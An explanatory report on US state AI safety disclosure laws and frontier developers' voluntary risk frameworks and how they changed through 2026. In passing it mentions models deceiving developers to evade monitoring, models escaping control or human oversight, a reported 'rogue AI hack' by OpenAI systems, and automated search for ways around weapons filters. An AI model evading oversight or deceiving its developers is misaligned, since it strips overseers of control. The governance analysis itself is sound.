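# Public safety disclosures and yearly risk-plan updates by advanced AI developers

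## Risk plans, model reports and incident reports

Public safety disclosures are documents in which developers of the most powerful AI models describe the dangers those models could pose to the public and how the developers address them. American developers at first published these documents voluntarily. In September 2025 California enacted the first state law to require them, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

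### The three documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) set these terms for the largest developers:

| Document | What it covers | When it is due | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk plan | The whole company's handling of catastrophic risk | Always in force; review at least once a year | Anyone |
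| Transparency report | One model | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Incident report | One event | Within 15 days of discovery in California, 72 hours in New York | A state office |

A developer's risk plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, might explain which test results would lead the developer to treat a model as able to help someone make a biological weapon. The plan would also describe the safeguards the developer would then add and who inside the company checks that this happens. The transparency report applies the plan to a single model. It gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may include all this in a system card, the longer technical report that companies already publish with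 a new model.

Readers can compare a company's risk plan with its report on a new model. If the model's result exceeds a limit in the plan, the report should also describe the safeguards the plan promised. If it doesn't, readers can ask the company why. In California, the attorney general may also have a case, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from ignoring their own plans.

The public does not see incident reports. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services and New York's to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. Beginning in January 2027, the California office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year. When an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large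 developers also give the same offices a confidential summary of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, by default every three months.

### Which companies and which dangers

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from a broad data set and can be adapted to many tasks. Ten thousand processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need to run continuously for about four months to perform that many operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to further train an existing model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Illinois uses the same threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

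Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger. Its main advantage, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results are available only once the model exists, and nobody can measure a model's effect on society until people are using it. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

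A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a risk plan. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish only the basic facts in the transparency report. The threshold is based on revenue, not investment, so a start-up with billions in funding but little revenue would count as small.

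The definition of catastrophic risk combines an amount of harm with a way of causing it. California's legislators wrote of a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
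- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the amount of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. New York uses the same wording as California, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version virtually identical.

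If a model acting without supervision broke into a hospital chain's computers and destroyed records and equipment worth $1.4 billion, the event would meet the threshold. The same attack with $300 million in damage and no injuries would not, and five such attacks would not count together as one catastrophe if they were separate incidents. A $5 billion fall in the hospital chain's share price would not count either, because the statute excludes losses in equity value. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and dangers from information that is already public in much the same form.

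A developer must plan for such risks in advance, but in most cases it has to report an incident only after someone has been harmed. Theft of model weights (the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves) is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

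### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to turn off models under their control. The bill also included yearly outside audits, duties that began before training, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

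Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He first wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where the technology was heading.

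According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the statement announcing the veto named Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, among the experts who would help. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group released a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17. The report took no position on any bill.

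### "Trust but verify"

The report's first argument for disclosure is that developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail, because they test them before anyone else can. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

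The report depends on what companies chose to reveal, because much of its evidence that the danger had grown since the veto comes from their system cards. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If Anthropic had not disclosed this, legislators without access to its tests would have had little chance of anticipating it.

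Lawmakers also have to act on incomplete evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma," a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly. Some experts placed large-scale harm decades away, and others within months. Disclosure is attractive because it produces evidence whoever turns out to be right, and it is a relatively light burden if the danger proves small. Bommasani and colleagues add that lawmakers need not see a harm happen before they take it seriously, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

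The paper draws on three historical failures for guidance. One was internet security. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s, but the internet's designers had built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained after the incident because by then they were part of the network's basic design. The paper concludes that safety is easiest to build in early.

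Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but publicly cast doubt on them for decades. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack. Much of the companies' evidence became public only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company called such projections uncertain.

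The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives. It also describes how pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts made people safer without crippling the industries concerned. However, every hazard in these examples turned out to be real. The report includes no cases where a feared danger never arrived, which would be a harder test of its argument.

The tobacco case also shows the limits of publication. Independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the industry drowned them out. The proposed approach is therefore "trust but verify". Governments should trust developers as the people who know their models best, and have them publish what they know. Outsiders should then check it, which requires legal protection for independent researchers who test models and for employees who report wrongdoing. Incident reports, like accident reports in aviation,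 provide information that no test before release can.

Critics of disclosure worry about security, trade secrets and cost. Bommasani and colleagues answer that companies can describe risks in general terms without giving instructions for causing harm, that sensitive details can go to the government alone, and that companies already produce most of this information for themselves. They think the industry is still so opaque that it could reveal much more with little or no sacrifice of other goals. This argument is persuasive for the early gains, but it will weaken as companies publish whatever is easy to publish. Other critics fear "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change. To guard against this, Bommasani and colleagues want clear standards for what companies publish and a plan for how officials will use it.

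### From the report to SB 53

On July 9, 2025, three weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report's recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's staff called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for what companies disclose. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

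The new law still selects models by the computing power used to train them, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most. Like SB 1047, it does not cover a small, specialized model, even a dangerous one. But the main duty it places on the companies it covers is to publish, so a badly drawn threshold does less damage than it would have under SB 1047.

SB 53 leaves out much of the verification. It protects whistleblowers, but it only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, not to use any. A later California law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

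The narrow definition of an incident has better support in the report, which advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials, and widening the criteria with experience. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on which models and developers count as frontier, but not on what counts as an incident. By September 2026 this gap had affected a real case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover that year's hack by OpenAI's systems.

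## The voluntary frameworks that came before the laws

AI companies had been writing risk plans for two years before California required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first plan that September. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its plan in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

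In these plans, a company promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model gains a dangerous ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, calls such promises "forcing functions". Once a company has said that a model with a given ability is unsafe without a given safeguard, its managers have a reason to finish that safeguard early, because otherwise they would have to hold back the model.

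### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish plans of this kind. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, as the deadline.

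Each company promised to assess its frontier models for severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. If safeguards could not do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". SB 53 has no such rule and lets developers decide what their plans forbid.

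The Seoul text gave the companies wide discretion. They chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed one. They could change their approach as the science developed if they announced the change and gave reasons. They could also withhold details from the public that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and share them with their home governments instead. The text includes no penalty for breaking a promise and no arrangement for anyone to check compliance.

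More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But METR found only twelve published plans when it counted some time after May 2025, so several signatories still had nothing that METR recognized as a plan.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean more extreme dangers than the state laws do, such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems. It deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document.

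Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers: help in making known chemical or biological weapons, help in making new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. A model meets the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and the doubling plausibly comes in large part from automating research.

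Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. For example, if developers triple the computing power they use for training in a normal year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined improvement is 9-fold. Two such years make an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if developers achieve that in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it does not necessarily double progress. The trend must also seem likely to bring still faster acceleration.

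At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, and have at least one outside expert review its reports on the results. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a much higher standard, which includes a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal a model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

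Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees select some of the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

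Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, and it disclosed this in an amended prospectus for investors on November 10 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated November 9, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the prospectus described the direction of the company's research. But Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where someone following the risk plan would look. The prospectus also did not name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected.

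### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025, and still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document about its legal duties.

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because the model could do serious damage before any customer had access to it.

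At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI commits to reviewing it at least once a year. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

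The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped mass manipulation, which the company no longer treated as a critical risk, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The new version was more demanding in other respects. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises it for covering the danger that a model used inside the company might act against its developers' intentions, which the old version had barely mentioned. But the reviewer concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

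OpenAI applied the cybersecurity threshold in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. It defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One level covers models that would substantially help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

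For misuse risks, version 3.1 raises the required protection against theft to what Google calls Security Level 2+. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second security level defined by the research organization RAND. It is still well below RAND's fourth level, which Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that can automate research or help develop new biological weapons.

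Google makes these decisions through internal governance bodies. The new version has a section on governance, but according to the analysis, that section is thin and the framework still depends on the company's judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says only that the company will keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. The page lists four versions in 23 months.

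### One promise through nine versions

Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Readers can follow that promise from 2023 to 2026 in the company's changelog.

| Version | What Anthropic did with the promise | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Made it, with detailed rules for testing | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept it, but replaced many detailed rules with general standards and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three | Specific methods went out of date, and frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
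| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept it, but dropped a pledge to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept it, but stopped requiring one set of safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do this, and theft was not the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced it with promises that depend on competitors | One company's pause might let careless rivals set the pace |
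| 3.1, April 2026 | Added that it may pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Kept the conditional promises, while changing definitions and the rules for outside review | Some definitions had missed the danger they were meant to capture |

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But in the same month that Anthropic first applied the policy's safeguards against weapons misuse to a model, Claude Opus 4, it made a small amendment that lowered the standard for insiders. Anthropic had a plausible argument that theft by an employee worried it less than large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions. Still, it could not have lowered the standard at that point if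 someone else had set it.

Version 3.0 changed the promise, and Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model capable of automating research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

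In a third situation, between these two, several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in this case, but says it would strongly consider doing so. This is the situation it expects. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

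In exchange, Anthropic added disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that covers its deployed models and its most dangerous internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version.

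*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they rely largely on what the company says about itself. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but warns that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. That seems a fair judgment of Anthropic's candor, but the change also makes it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic has broken its promise. Anyone could have accused it of breaking the old promise if it trained a dangerous model without safeguards, but to show that it had broken the new one, they would also need to know how far ahead it was and how well its competitors had protected themselves.

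### Checks on whether companies do what they say

Evidence from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

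In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, which the policy's public history still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, replaced some tests without first updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and, in one area, failed to design tests to show the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses had not made its models appreciably more dangerous. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it alone judged the lapses, and it dealt with the late evaluations partly by doubling the time allowed.

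*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) graded twelve companies' published plans against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another. The study measured what the companies had written, which may differ from what they did, and it predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's plans.

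In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, from August 2025, Wang and colleagues scored the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores rely only on public information, a company that protected its weights well but never described how would also score zero.

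METR had much better access in the autumn of 2026, but to only one company. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August risk report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July 15. But METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its research threshold by then, four months before the company announced that it had. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July 15.

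The disagreement was over Anthropic's public statement that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers could not have known from it how close the company was to the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the removals had affected them. Readers therefore have a second opinion from a well-informed organization, but little of the evidence they would need to judge it.

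### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a series of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He presented them as first moves toward rules that he wants Congress to make compulsory for every frontier developer. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*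 (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

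No disclosure law required any of this, and SB 53 lets Anthropic decide when to train and release its models. Anthropic's own policy did not clearly require a delay either, since Amodei described American developers as closely matched and "rarely more than a few months apart". The company was using the freedom to pause stated in version 3.1 of that policy.

The training delay probably had a small effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait looks more important. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about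 two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These numbers come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development and are very uncertain.

The delay is also hard to verify from outside. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. That is possible, but outsiders would then be relying on a whistleblower to establish a basic fact. The share price doesn't help verify the delay either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock rose on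 the news, so investors evidently did not expect the pause to cost the company much.

### The case for voluntary plans, and against

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first plan two years before Newsom signed SB 53, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra within a day, whereas California gives developers 15 days to report an incident that has already happened.

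Developers also know which definitions work in practice. Anthropic first described its research threshold as squeezing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could refer to either the models' abilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026. In July it settled a harder case, deciding that the threshold is not met when AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. A legislature would have struggled to make two such corrections in a year. But the July version took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. There is no sign that the company changed the definition for that reason, but when a developer rewrites a rule that is about to affect it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is fixing the rule or avoiding it.

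Voluntary plans let companies try things that nobody yet knows how to regulate. Anthropic calls outside review of its risk reports an experiment, because no established organizations or procedures exist for it. Setting public goals also seems to push companies to meet them, at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before its deadline. The goal was for the system to match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses, and the company assessed the result itself.

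Amodei adds that competition for staff spreads good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is an interested party, but OpenAI and Google did follow Anthropic with their own plans within eight months.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, but it risks criticism, resignations and perhaps the loss of some customers. It can also change the promise before breaking it. OpenAI's leadership and Anthropic's board can each approve a weaker plan without outside consent, and publishing the change informs the public but gives no one the power to stop it.

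Competition makes this worse, because both companies have said that their rivals' conduct may affect their own standards. One careless developer could therefore weaken protections at several others. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 is in effect an argument for regulation, because if pausing alone is not viable for the company, a rule that also binds its competitors would remove the reason for weakening the promise. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers judge whether the developers' safety arguments are good enough.

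Voluntary plans also do not cover companies that never write one, since those companies have set no thresholds and made no promises. The developers that sign commitments and invite reviewers are probably the ones that already take the danger most seriously. METR's deepest review so far, for example, was of the company that published the first plan.

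## What California's SB 53 requires over a year

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a risk plan. Most of the law's duties are in section 22757.12 of California's business code. Some recur every three months or every year, and others apply when a company releases a model, changes its plan or discovers an incident.

### The ten subjects of a risk plan

The plan must describe how the developer approaches each of these subjects:

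1. Standards: how it draws on national and international standards and on practices that the industry broadly accepts.
2. Thresholds: how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them. It may set several levels, as OpenAI does with High and Critical.
3. Safeguards: what it does to reduce the danger, given the results of those tests.
4. The decision to go ahead: how it reviews the test results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
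5. Outside assessors: how it uses third parties to judge the risks and whether the safeguards work.
6. Updates: how it revises the plan, what events trigger a revision, and how it decides that a modified model differs enough from the old one to need a new transparency report.
7. Security: how it stops outsiders and its own staff from stealing or altering the weights of unreleased models.
8. Incidents: how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.
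9. Internal governance: how it makes sure that its staff actually follow these procedures.
10. Internal use: how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The statute sets no minimum standard for these approaches. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its approach by promising to hold back any model that helps untrained volunteers complete four of the five steps in making a pathogen, or by promising only to consider its test results case by case.

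The plan is legally binding because the developer has a duty to comply with it. If the first developer releases a model that helps volunteers complete all five steps, it breaks state law as well as its own promise. If the second developer released the same model, the attorney general would struggle to show that it had broken any promise.

### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

A large developer must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the plan, it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

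These two duties are independent. If a review leads to no changes, the developer doesn't have to disclose anything, including whether the review took place or who conducted it. The 30-day deadline applies to each material modification, whenever it happens, so a developer that makes four in a year must publish four justifications.

The law does not define a material modification. The term clearly covers abolishing a threshold but not correcting a spelling mistake. A developer could argue either way about testing its models half as often, or about replacing a numerical limit with the judgment of its safety staff. The length of a change is a poor guide, since Anthropic needed only a small amendment in May 2025 to lower its protection against theft by insiders. The law also sets no minimum for the justification, so a developer might offer only a sentence about keeping up with the latest science.

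The requirement to review a plan "once per year" has two possible meanings. If it means every 12 months, each review is due within 12 months of the last. If it means every calendar year, a developer could review its plan on January 2, 2027, and again on December 31, 2028, almost two years later. Under both readings, companies covered when the law took effect on January 1, 2026, have until the end of that year to complete their first review.

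A more serious gap is that developers have 30 days after a change to publish it. A developer could raise a threshold on May 3, release a model under the more lenient rule on May 10, and publish the new text on June 2. Whether the release complied with the plan would depend on which version was binding on May 10, which the law does not specify. The attorney general would have a good argument for the older version, which was the public one on May 10, because the statute requires the developer to publish and comply with the same document. Anthropic's policy avoids the problem by requiring the company to publish new text by the day it takes effect.

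### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven basic items in its transparency report: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow the plan for that model. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports. Because only summaries are required, a company can leave out its test questions, its scores, and its reasoning from the scores to its conclusion.

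Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count, nor does using it within the company. A developer could therefore use its most capable model internally to write code and conduct research for a year without publishing a report on it.

Developers largely decide for themselves whether a model has been "substantially modified", and must explain in their plans how they decide. A company that releases small improvements every few weeks has a reason to set a high threshold, because each substantial modification requires another report.

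### Confidential reports to the state

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state learns about unreleased models through these summaries. They are due every three months by default. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing, and the statute does not require the office to agree.

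According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this duty because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment," so a developer that had made none would apparently have nothing to summarize, although it would then have trouble reconciling that with what its plan says about internal use.

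The emergency office (Cal OES) has a web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff who specifically need to know their contents.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't define discovery, which could mean the first suspicious sign or the conclusion of an investigation, possibly weeks later. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report.

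According to the committee, a developer must send this report even if an imminent danger has already required it to alert the police or another authority within 24 hours.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Either the office or the attorney general may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

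The office can also designate, by regulation, a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules it finds at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules satisfies California's rules on incidents by doing so, but violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal rules.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may remove information from a published plan or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete text for five years.

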